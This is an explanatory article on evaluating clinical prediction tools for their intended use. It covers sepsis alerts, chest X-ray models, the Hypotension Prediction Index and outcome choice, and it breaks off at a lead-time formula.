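# Evaluating clinical prediction tools for their intended use

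## Clinical prediction tools and the figures used to judge them

A clinical prediction tool estimates a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, so that someone can decide what to do about it. It may be software that runs in the background of a hospital's records, or a short score that a doctor adds up by hand. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* separates diagnostic tools, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic tools, which estimate whether it will develop. The Wells score is a diagnostic tool that estimates the chance that a patient with a suspected deep vein clot has one.

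Clinical prediction tools are now common in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They estimate that 70% of hospitals use AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and 59% use it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software in which staff keep notes, orders and test results.

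Similar kinds of scores can lead to very different actions. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' health record software, is used to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score crosses a cut-off, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and has to interrupt other work to assess the patient.

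*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* describes a tool at UC Davis Health in California that estimates each patient's risk of a hospital stay or emergency visit over the next 12 months. The tool helps staff find people who might benefit from a care manager. It in effect gives them a ranked list, which they can work down from the top without needing to respond urgently.

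QRISK3 gives a numerical estimate of a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. The doctor and patient can look at the figure together in a consultation and discuss whether, for example, a statin is worth taking. The patient may well remember the number afterwards.

Developers and researchers tend to judge all of these tools by retrospective validation, whatever the action. They run the tool on the records of past patients, look up who went on to have the event, and report how well the scores match the outcomes. This evidence is stronger when the validation is external, meaning that the patients come from a place or period that the developers did not use to build the tool. Many tools are never validated externally. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury in the intensive care unit*, a review of tools that predict kidney injury, only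 about a third of the studies included an external validation. Where studies reported both internal and external results, the main performance figure was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external patients.

That main figure is usually the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It makes more sense next to the simpler figures.

### Five figures from one hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions, 300 of which involve sepsis, so the prevalence (the share of admissions with the condition) is 3%. Its sepsis tool flags every admission that scores at or above a set threshold. Staff later review the records and count the sepsis cases among the flagged and unflagged admissions.

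| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,164 | 1,344 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,536 | 8,656 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the tool flags: 180 of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves alone: 8,536 of 9,700, or 88%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the event. Here that is 180 of 1,344, or 13.4%. (The 1,344 flags also happen to cover 13.4% of all admissions, which is a coincidence.)

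A nurse who answers these flags will find sepsis in about one of every seven or eight patients, which is hard to guess from a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. The proportion is low because 12% of the 9,700 patients without sepsis are also flagged, which adds about 1,160 false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity are both conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the score appears. PPV is the proportion of flagged patients who have the condition, so it applies directly to the patient the nurse has been alerted to.

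Accuracy would be an even worse guide. The tool classifies 8,716 of the 10,000 admissions correctly (87%), but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 97% of them.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, each of the 300 admissions with sepsis can be paired with each of the 9,700 without, which makes 2,910,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. The table above describes only one threshold, so it does not determine the invented tool's AUROC. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.84, or roughly 2.4 million pairs in the right order.

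Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. The simplest check is to add up the predicted risks of all 10,000 admissions, which should total about 300, the number with sepsis. If the total is 600, the predicted risks are on average twice as high as they should be. A finer check is to group patients by predicted risk. Among those with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have sepsis. Researchers show this in a calibration plot, with predicted risk on one axis and the observed rate on the other.

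A tool can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of the ADNEX model, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than its predicted risks added up to. They also note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the patients would stay the same, but every woman with cancer would then appear to have almost no risk. This might do no harm if the tool were used only to rank patients, but it would seriously mislead patients whose doctors told them their predicted risk.

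### What AUROC is good for, and what it leaves out

Some of the criticism of AUROC is undeserved. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common complaint that it misleads when the event is rare. AUROC measures how well a tool ranks patients, whether the event is rare or common, and it misleads only when people take it for a measure of something else. The usual substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the prevalence and has no clear interpretation.

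AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so readers can use it to compare studies even when each hospital chose its own. Anyone with old records and a list of outcomes can calculate it cheaply. It is also a decent way to screen out weak tools. When researchers tested the first Epic Sepsis Model in nine hospitals for a 2023 paper, the AUROC at one of them was 0.54. At that level, patients with sepsis score barely higher than other patients, and a hospital that gets such a result can stop there and avoid the cost of a trial. AUROC works best for comparing two tools on the same patients, because the case mix is identical.

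A high AUROC gives much less guidance than a low one. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no threshold above which a tool counts as useful.

Moving the threshold changes how many patients a tool flags and how many of those have the condition, but not its AUROC. The invented tool has an AUROC of 0.84 and the same bell curves at every threshold. If the hospital raises the threshold until sensitivity falls to 40%, the tool flags about 570 admissions, and 21% of them have sepsis. If the hospital lowers it until sensitivity reaches 80%, the tool flags about 2,940 admissions and the PPV is 8%. Staff would then have about five times as many patients to look at.

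Prevalence matters just as much. PPV follows from three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The invented tool's sensitivity and specificity are realistic. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems and set the threshold at each so that sensitivity was 60%. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was 88%, the same as in the invented hospital. But the PPV was 26%, about double the invented hospital's, because 6.4% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis instead of 3%.

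In the same study, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four sites, 0.92, and a PPV of 20%. Oregon had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher PPV. The tool ranked patients better at MetroHealth, but staff there would have met more false alarms for each real case because only 1.8% of patients had sepsis. Comparing the two sites by AUROC would therefore have given the wrong answer about which was better for staff. The cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity also varied widely, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so copying another hospital's cut-off would not have given the same sensitivity.

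If each of the 180 true flags in the invented hospital went up an hour after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, the flags would be worthless, but an AUROC that uses one score per stay could be just as high. Whether a score comes early enough to matter depends on what the staff already knew, and the AUROC compares pairs of scores without taking that into account.

The AUROC also leaves out the action that follows a prediction. Doctors can use ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery or, outside specialist centres, to decide whether to refer a woman to one. A false positive means unnecessary major surgery in the first case and probably an anxious trip to a specialist centre in the second, but the AUROC is 0.91 for both. Even for the choice of surgery alone, the thresholds that clinicians from several countries found acceptable in a discussion ranged from a 5% to a 40% risk of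 cancer. Another measure, net benefit, accounts for such judgements by giving false positives a weight.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because researchers have tested it often and in many ways. Epic developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation.

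In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. This differs from Epic's figure partly because the Michigan team and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

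With a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the tool flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843, so 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis (the PPV). Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

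These results are poor, but they do not show whether the tool could have helped anyone. The paper also reports that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, 183 set off the tool's alert and did not get timely antibiotics from the staff. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, defined timely as before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. These 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, are the ones for whom an alert might have made a difference.

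Of the 843 cases the tool caught, 183 got late treatment. The other 660, more than three quarters, got prompt antibiotics anyway. The 183 treated late were about one in 38 of the 6,971 hospitalisations the tool flagged.

Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the tool missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Staff were also late in treating 183 patients whom the tool had flagged, so it flagged about a fifth of the roughly 860 patients treated late. That is lower than its overall sensitivity of a third, possibly because patients whom doctors find hard to recognise are hard for software to recognise too. The tool therefore did worse among the patients who most needed it.

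The 7% is a share of all sepsis cases. A news report from the time, Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, incorrectly described it as the share of clinicians' missed cases that the tool identified. The share of late-treated cases is the fifth just mentioned, which is still low but three times as high.

In a statement that Jercich quotes, Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team screening broadly, and that attending physicians and nurses should have a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold can only increase the 67% of cases missed. Epic also said that the tool is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, and cited the 183 as people whom staff might otherwise have missed.

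The critics and the company both cited 183, which seems right. A hospital deciding whether to switch the tool on can weigh that number against the 6,971 alerts and judge whether the benefit justifies them. An AUROC of 0.63 shows only that the tool ranks patients weakly. Even 183 is roughly an upper limit on how many patients the alerts could have helped, at this threshold and under this definition of late treatment, because old records cannot show whether a doctor would have acted on the alert or whether the patient would have done better.

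### Epic's tools across many hospitals

Michigan is only one medical centre, and its results may have been unusually poor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 2026) reviewed external validations of any Epic prediction tool from January 2018 to August 2025. The team, from the New York hospital system Northwell Health, found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and pooled the AUROCs for the five tools with more than one study.

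| Epic tool | Outside studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (unplanned intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis Model | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Epic's figures are higher in every row. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools, the confidence intervals do not overlap. For the Deterioration Index, the figures are almost the same, so it would be unfair to judge all of Epic's tools alike.

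Patel and colleagues measured heterogeneity in the pooled results, the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences rather than chance, and found it was at least 93% for every tool. The sepsis row is based on three papers, two of them from Michigan. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A hospital's own AUROC could well be higher or lower than the pooled 0.65, which is why Patel and colleagues advise every buyer to run the tool silently on its own patients first.

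Patel and colleagues chose AUROC as the measure for their review because it does not depend on a threshold, and they excluded papers that did not report it. They also wanted to pool calibration, but most of the studies had not reported it. They excluded studies of downstream effects, such as changes in treatment, because the review was about validation. The review is therefore a careful assessment of how well Epic's tools rank patients, covering more than two million people, but it contains almost no evidence on whether the rankings were useful to staff.

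The studies that did report a threshold show that a tool's performance at the same threshold can differ widely between settings. At a score of 45, Epic's End-of-Life Care Index identified 63% of deaths among Stanford patients with metastatic cancer, with a PPV of 38%. Among people aged 65 and over in the south-eastern United States, the same cut-off identified 23% of deaths, with a PPV of 22%, although the AUROC was higher in this group (0.82 against 0.73).

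Epic replied that the studies mainly covered its first-generation tools. A spokesperson told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own data, and that an independent study had validated it at four health systems. That study, by Wong, Currey and colleagues, found that the second version outperformed the first at all four sites, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It also reports Epic's own count of users for August 2025, the month in which Patel and colleagues' search ended. By that count, 95 health care organisations used the new model, but more than 100 still used the old one.

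## Writing down the use, then choosing patients and outcomes to fit it

A hospital can use the same sepsis score in several ways, and a test that suits one use can give misleading results for another. So before pulling any records, an evaluator should write a statement of use, specifying who will act on the output, when, for which patients, what they will do, and what this use will be compared with.

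Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2020), in *Aim for Clinical Utility, Not Just Predictive Accuracy*, argue that researchers have to specify a tool's intended use at the start of a study. They note that hundreds of risk scores exist for cardiovascular disease alone, and that doctors never use the vast majority of such tools. They suggest this is because a risk score alone gives a doctor little to act on. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 30% risk still has to decide whether that is high enough to change the treatment, and what to change it to.

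Sachs and colleagues use the example of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. A model predicts the risk that a newly diagnosed patient will have major abdominal surgery within five years. The researchers first list the possible actions, which are to prescribe a thiopurine (a drug that suppresses the immune system) or a thiopurine plus a biologic (a more targeted drug). Then they set a rule that patients whose predicted risk is above a cut-off get both drugs and the rest get only the thiopurine. The outcome is the share of patients who have surgery within five years. They compare the rule with usual care for the same kind of patient, and follow-up starts around diagnosis because the doctor chooses the first treatment then.

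After writing all this down, the evaluator can ask whether fewer patients would have surgery if doctors followed the rule, which is a different question from whether the model ranks patients well. A randomised trial of the rule against usual care would answer it best. Without a trial, Sachs and colleagues propose imitating one using existing records. This works only if some patients at each risk level received each treatment, and if the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which nobody can fully check.

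Developers cannot foresee every way that hospitals will want to apply a score. A hospital with a new use for an existing score needs to write down that use and test the score for it, but it doesn't need a new model. Sachs and colleagues point out that a team can take a finished model from elsewhere and start from the decision rule.

### One score, two uses

The invented hospital could use its sepsis score to alert the bedside nurse whenever a patient's score crosses a threshold, or to give a specialist sepsis nurse a list every morning of the 20 ward patients with the highest scores. Here are the two statements of use.

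| Item | Bedside alert | Daily watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to assess this patient for sepsis now | Which ward patients to watch more closely today |
| User | The patient's own nurse, then the doctor on call | A sepsis nurse who covers all the wards |
| Moment | Within minutes of the score crossing the threshold, day or night | 7 a.m., once a day |
| Eligible patients | Adults in the emergency department or on a ward whom nobody is treating for sepsis | Adults on a ward at 7 a.m. whom nobody is treating for sepsis |
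| Action | Examine the patient, take blood tests, consider antibiotics | Read the chart, order extra checks of vital signs, talk to the ward team |
| Capacity | Whatever the nurse can fit around other patients | 20 patients a day |
| Comparator | Routine checks and the staff's own judgement | 20 patients whom the sepsis nurse picks without the score |
| Harm of a wrong flag | An interruption, needless tests and perhaps antibiotics, less trust in the next alert | Some extra checks, and a place on the list that another patient needed |

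These two uses need different tests. For the alert, the evaluator should find when each patient's score first crossed the threshold, check whether staff had already begun to act, and count the false alerts. For the watchlist, the evaluator should take each patient's score at 7 a.m. every day, select the 20 highest, and count how many of those patients developed sepsis before the next list came out. The watchlist has no fixed threshold to test, because the twentieth-highest score changes from day to day. The evaluator should also compare the list with 20 patients the sepsis nurse chose unaided.

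The two tests can give different results for the same patient. If a patient's score is low at 7 a.m. and jumps past the alert threshold at 2 p.m., and sepsis begins at 6 p.m., the alert gives four hours' warning but the morning watchlist misses the patient. Another patient, whose score stays moderately high all week without crossing the threshold, would never trigger the alert but might be among the top 20 every morning.

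Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 emergency visits and hospital stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Staff did not see the scores. Under the sepsis definition most common in research, half of the cases began within 4.1 hours of the patient's arrival. If patients arrive evenly around the clock, a once-a-day list would come out before sepsis began in at most about 17% of those early cases (4.1 ÷ 24).

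The watchlist might still be worth having. A quarter of the cases began more than 25 hours after arrival, so those patients were in hospital for at least one morning list before onset. The median time to onset was 35 hours among patients admitted directly, against 2.9 hours among those admitted from the emergency department. The hospital should therefore judge the list by how well it finds sepsis that develops on the wards, and should not expect it to help with cases that begin at or soon after arrival. A test that used each patient's highest score from the whole stay would make the list look far better than it is, since that score could come at any hour.

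### Watching how staff make the decision

Several rows of such a table are guesses until someone has watched the staff at work. De Hond, Vosslamber and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *When, where, who, what, and why*. Observers record the time, place, people and materials involved in a decision (the physical workflow) and the factors that sway it (the cognitive workflow). The researchers tried the method on the decision to move a patient from intensive care to an ordinary ward, and say it needs further validation in other settings.

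In *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues studied how intensive care staff take patients off mechanical ventilators. They combined cognitive task analysis, which breaks down the thinking behind a task, with work domain analysis, which maps the goals and constraints of a workplace.

Observing how staff work can reveal problems that no validation would find. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, notes that a tool can work technically inside the health record and still achieve nothing, because responsibility is unclear, the output arrives too late, or staff have no feasible way to act on it. If an observer in the invented hospital finds that ward teams settle the day's plan at a 6.30 a.m. handover, a 7 a.m. list is too late. The hospital would have to move the list to 6 a.m., and the evaluator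 would have to test the 6 a.m. scores, which might lack the morning's blood results.

### Choosing the patients

The evaluator can now check whether the test records include the eligible patients in realistic proportions. Chest X-rays are a well-known example of what can go wrong. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

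Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that labels chest X-rays with any of 14 conditions. The model was another researcher's reproduction of an earlier one, and the X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and the team calculated the results separately for the two groups.

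| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the drain. But a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. If the statement of use is "warn a doctor about a pneumothorax that nobody has noticed", the eligible patients are those without a drain and the relevant figure is 0.77. The overall figure of 0.87 matched what the model's original developers had reported, so it would not have looked suspicious.

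An evaluator who wrote down the use would have known to look at untreated patients, but the dataset did not record who had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such hidden subgroups. An expert can list the important ones in advance and label the test cases, but may not think of them all. Someone can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the drains were found, but rare subgroups are easy to miss this way. Or an algorithm can sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, this gave a low-error cluster in which 84% of cases had drains and a high-error cluster in which 17% did, but on a set of limb X-rays it found nothing useful.

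Five years after *Hidden Stratification*, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reported signs of the same shortcut in two chest X-ray datasets. It also linked the drains to a known performance gap between male and female patients. The gap was significant when the researchers left the proportion of drains as it was, but not when they balanced it. An evaluator who compared only men with women would have found the gap but not its cause.

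*Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a detector whose developers started from its intended use. They wanted to move larger pneumothoraces up the queue at night, when an X-ray may wait hours for a radiologist. They worried that radiologists would ignore a tool with too many false alarms, so they reported a version with a specificity of 97%. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, its PPV is 12.5%, or one real case for every eight X-rays flagged. Based on these figures, it finds only about 40% of all pneumothoraces. Missing that many would be dangerous in a tool for ruling the condition out, but it is easier to defend in one that reorders a queue, because a radiologist still reads every X-ray and the developers say that nobody should rely on the tool for small pneumothoraces.

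### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The chest X-ray test contained too many easy cases of the disease. An evaluator can also mistakenly leave out the patients without the event who are hardest to tell apart from those with it.

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, runs on a monitor in the operating theatre and uses the patient's arterial pressure waveform to calculate a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a higher chance that mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, will soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. In the developers' external validation, the AUROC for predictions five minutes ahead was 0.95.

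Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, thought the curve behind this figure looked improbable. At one threshold, the index had a sensitivity above 60% and a specificity of about 100%, so it almost never gave a false alarm, which is implausible because surgery is so unpredictable.

They traced the result to how the developers chose their samples. A positive sample was a reading taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, whatever the pressure was at the time. A negative sample was the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75. Every reading below 75 in the data therefore came before an episode of hypotension, so a simple alarm that sounded below 75 would never have given a false alarm. Anaesthetists do see patients whose pressure is 70 now and 80 fifteen minutes later, but the data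 could not include them.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated the effect with invented pressure readings that predicted hypotension modestly well, then removed the negative samples below 75 and changed nothing else. An editorial in the same issue, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, reports that the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.93 and the specificity of a reading below 75 rose from about 70% to 100%. The editorial also cites a study of real patients in which a similar restriction raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.88 for a simple extrapolation from two pressure readings.

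This does not prove that the index is no better than a blood pressure reading. The algorithm is proprietary, so the simulation could only cover pressure itself. The index did better in the one earlier validation that compared the two, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.81, but that study did not explain its sampling well enough to show whether it had the same flaw. Another study avoided the flaw and found an AUROC of 0.77 for the index, but it included only 77 episodes of hypotension.

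The original developers had defended the exclusion, arguing that false alarms for patients whose pressure ended up between 65 and 75 were not an important limitation and could even be beneficial, presumably because those patients were already close to hypotension. Two years after the criticism, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), a group of ten that included four Edwards employees, acknowledged in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* that the first validation had left out this "grey zone". They reanalysed data from nine earlier studies by two methods to reflect how clinicians use the index.

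Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the alarms as an anaesthetist would encounter them, using records from 91 operations in Amsterdam. The index shows a pop-up alert when it stays at 85 or more for 40 seconds. These pop-ups had a PPV of 56%, against 27% for a plain alarm that sounds as soon as mean arterial pressure falls below 72, and the two gave about the same warning time. When the researchers made the plain alarm wait 40 seconds too, the differences largely disappeared. The pop-ups came 2.6 minutes before hypotension on average, much less than the five to fifteen minutes in the developers' validation.

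The comparator row in the statement of use is therefore very important here, because the anaesthetist already has the blood pressure on the monitor and the index is useful only for what it adds to that number. It may not add much. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a review, cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the current pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99. Small trials have mostly found that care guided by the index shortens hypotension, as in *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (a median of 7 minutes against 46). But such care did not reduce kidney injury in a trial of 150 lung-surgery patients described in *Year in Review 2025*.

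Sepsis tools have a milder version of the same problem, because most people who come to a hospital are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. For predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An evaluation should include the visits that ended with the patient going home if the hospital plans to run alerts in the emergency department, but should leave them out if the tool is for a ward watchlist, which would never rank those patients.

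### Choosing the outcome

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to patient records, such as "signs of infection plus a failing organ". Several such rules exist, and Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same model on the same patients under three of them. They measured positive predictive value (PPV) and lead time at thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

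| Definition | Main purpose | Cases | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, so one product could look clearly better than another just because their makers used different definitions. The model's AUROC was highest under SEP-1, even though Mass General Brigham had trained it on Sepsis-3. Its PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition. Staff would examine about 9 patients to find one case of sepsis under Sepsis-3 and about 17 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

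The definitions also set the time of onset differently. Under Sepsis-3, onset is the first blood culture or antibiotic. Under SEP-1, it is when the patient has both organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation. An hour of lead time therefore means something different in each row, and a hospital should not choose a definition because it gives the longest lead time.

A hospital that wants to improve its reported quality figures has a good reason to use SEP-1. Choosing a definition for a bedside alert is harder, because none of the three was meant to mark when a nurse or doctor should act.

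In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) turned eight real cases of sepsis into short written vignettes and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would have started antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

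Eight cases are not many, and sepsis is easier to recognise in a written summary than on a busy ward. Still, if the seven hours are even roughly right, an alert with the median lead time that Dutta and colleagues found, 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, would come more than three hours after these clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. The two studies covered different patients, so this comparison is rough, but it shows why a positive lead time doesn't prove that an alert arrives in time to help.

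The dispute over the first Epic Sepsis Model also centred on outcomes. Epic had trained it on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Singh, of the Michigan team, called this problematic in a University of Michigan article because billing practices vary between hospitals and services. Singh also objected that Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a model trained on such data learns to predict when they will notice it. That makes it poorly suited to a bedside alert, which is meant to help clinicians who haven't yet noticed the sepsis.

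Billing codes do have advantages. Every American hospital has them, and a coder assigns them after discharge with the whole record available, whereas a rule based on laboratory values can pick up patients whose organs are failing for reasons other than sepsis. Codes would be the right outcome for a tool meant to forecast next year's sepsis bills.

It is hard to say how much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite one outside validation of the first version that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, while Michigan found 0.63 with a definition based on SEP-1, but the two studies also had different patients. Dutta and colleagues' own study, which used the same patients and model throughout, suggests that changing the definition can move the AUROC by 0.09. Hospitals train the second version on the Sepsis-3 definition,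 so the objection to billing codes applies only to the first version.

The wrong outcome can also harm one group of patients more than another. The best-known case is a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help from care managers, much like the UC Davis tool. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that the tool predicted each patient's future health care costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and sicker patients usually cost more.

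However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The tool therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the cutoff for qualifying automatically for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. If the tool had given equally sick patients the same scores, 47% of those who qualified would have been Black, rather than 18%.

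A standard validation would not have caught this error. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the tool was well calibrated for both groups on the outcome its developers had chosen. Finding the error requires checking whether that outcome fits the care managers' job. They help people with complicated illnesses, so the outcome should measure illness rather than cost.

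### Models with no declared use

Hospitals use general language models that have no statement of intended use. A doctor might ask the same model to summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and check an X-ray. Developers usually publish average benchmark scores, which combine many tasks and patients into one figure.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues for judging generative AI separately for each combination of stakeholder, goal and context, in effect writing many short statements of use. It recommends comparing people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI, so that evaluators don't credit the model with what staff would have managed without it. It also recommends testing people unassisted after they have used the model for some time, in case their own skills have declined. The same scheme applies to older tools. From a review of the Epic Sepsis Model, the paper concludes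 that recalculating predictive performance is not enough to explain why a tool did or did not help.

There are far too many combinations to test, so a hospital can decide which uses it will support, test those, and check from time to time what staff actually ask. It should define each use narrowly. "Reading chest X-rays", for example, is too broad. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general and medical models that interpret images, and found that a respectable average can hide failure on particular findings. The researchers repeated their main test on a pneumothorax dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each case on the image, because the labels in the usual public datasets come from written reports. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings, so that differences in case mix would not be mistaken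 for differences in the models' performance.

*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* reports a test of one such narrow use. After inserting a catheter into a large vein near the heart, intensive care doctors check on an X-ray that the tip is in the right place and that the needle has not caused a pneumothorax. The researchers gave the same X-rays to general models and to experienced intensive care doctors, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model or doctor who gives the same answer every time scores 0.5. On good-quality X-rays, the doctors averaged 0.75 for tip position and 0.77 for pneumothorax, while the models averaged 0.50 for both.

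The test included few pneumothorax cases, so the figures for that task are uncertain. The models tested will soon be out of date, if they aren't already, but a hospital can still use the same task, X-rays and doctors' scores to test a newer model before letting staff rely on it for checking catheters.

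## Testing the tool before clinicians have recognised the problem

The invented hospital's bedside alert is meant for patients whom nobody is treating for sepsis, but an ordinary validation doesn't check whether anyone already suspected it. In the earlier example, a patient's score passes the alert threshold at 2 p.m., four hours before sepsis begins, and the validation would count the alert as correct. But a doctor may have examined the patient at 1 p.m., suspected sepsis, and ordered blood cultures, which look for bacteria, and a lactate test, which helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen. The doctor would then have learned nothing new from the alert.

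Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, split lead time into two parts:

lead time over the event = lead time over clinical recognition + time from recognition to the event

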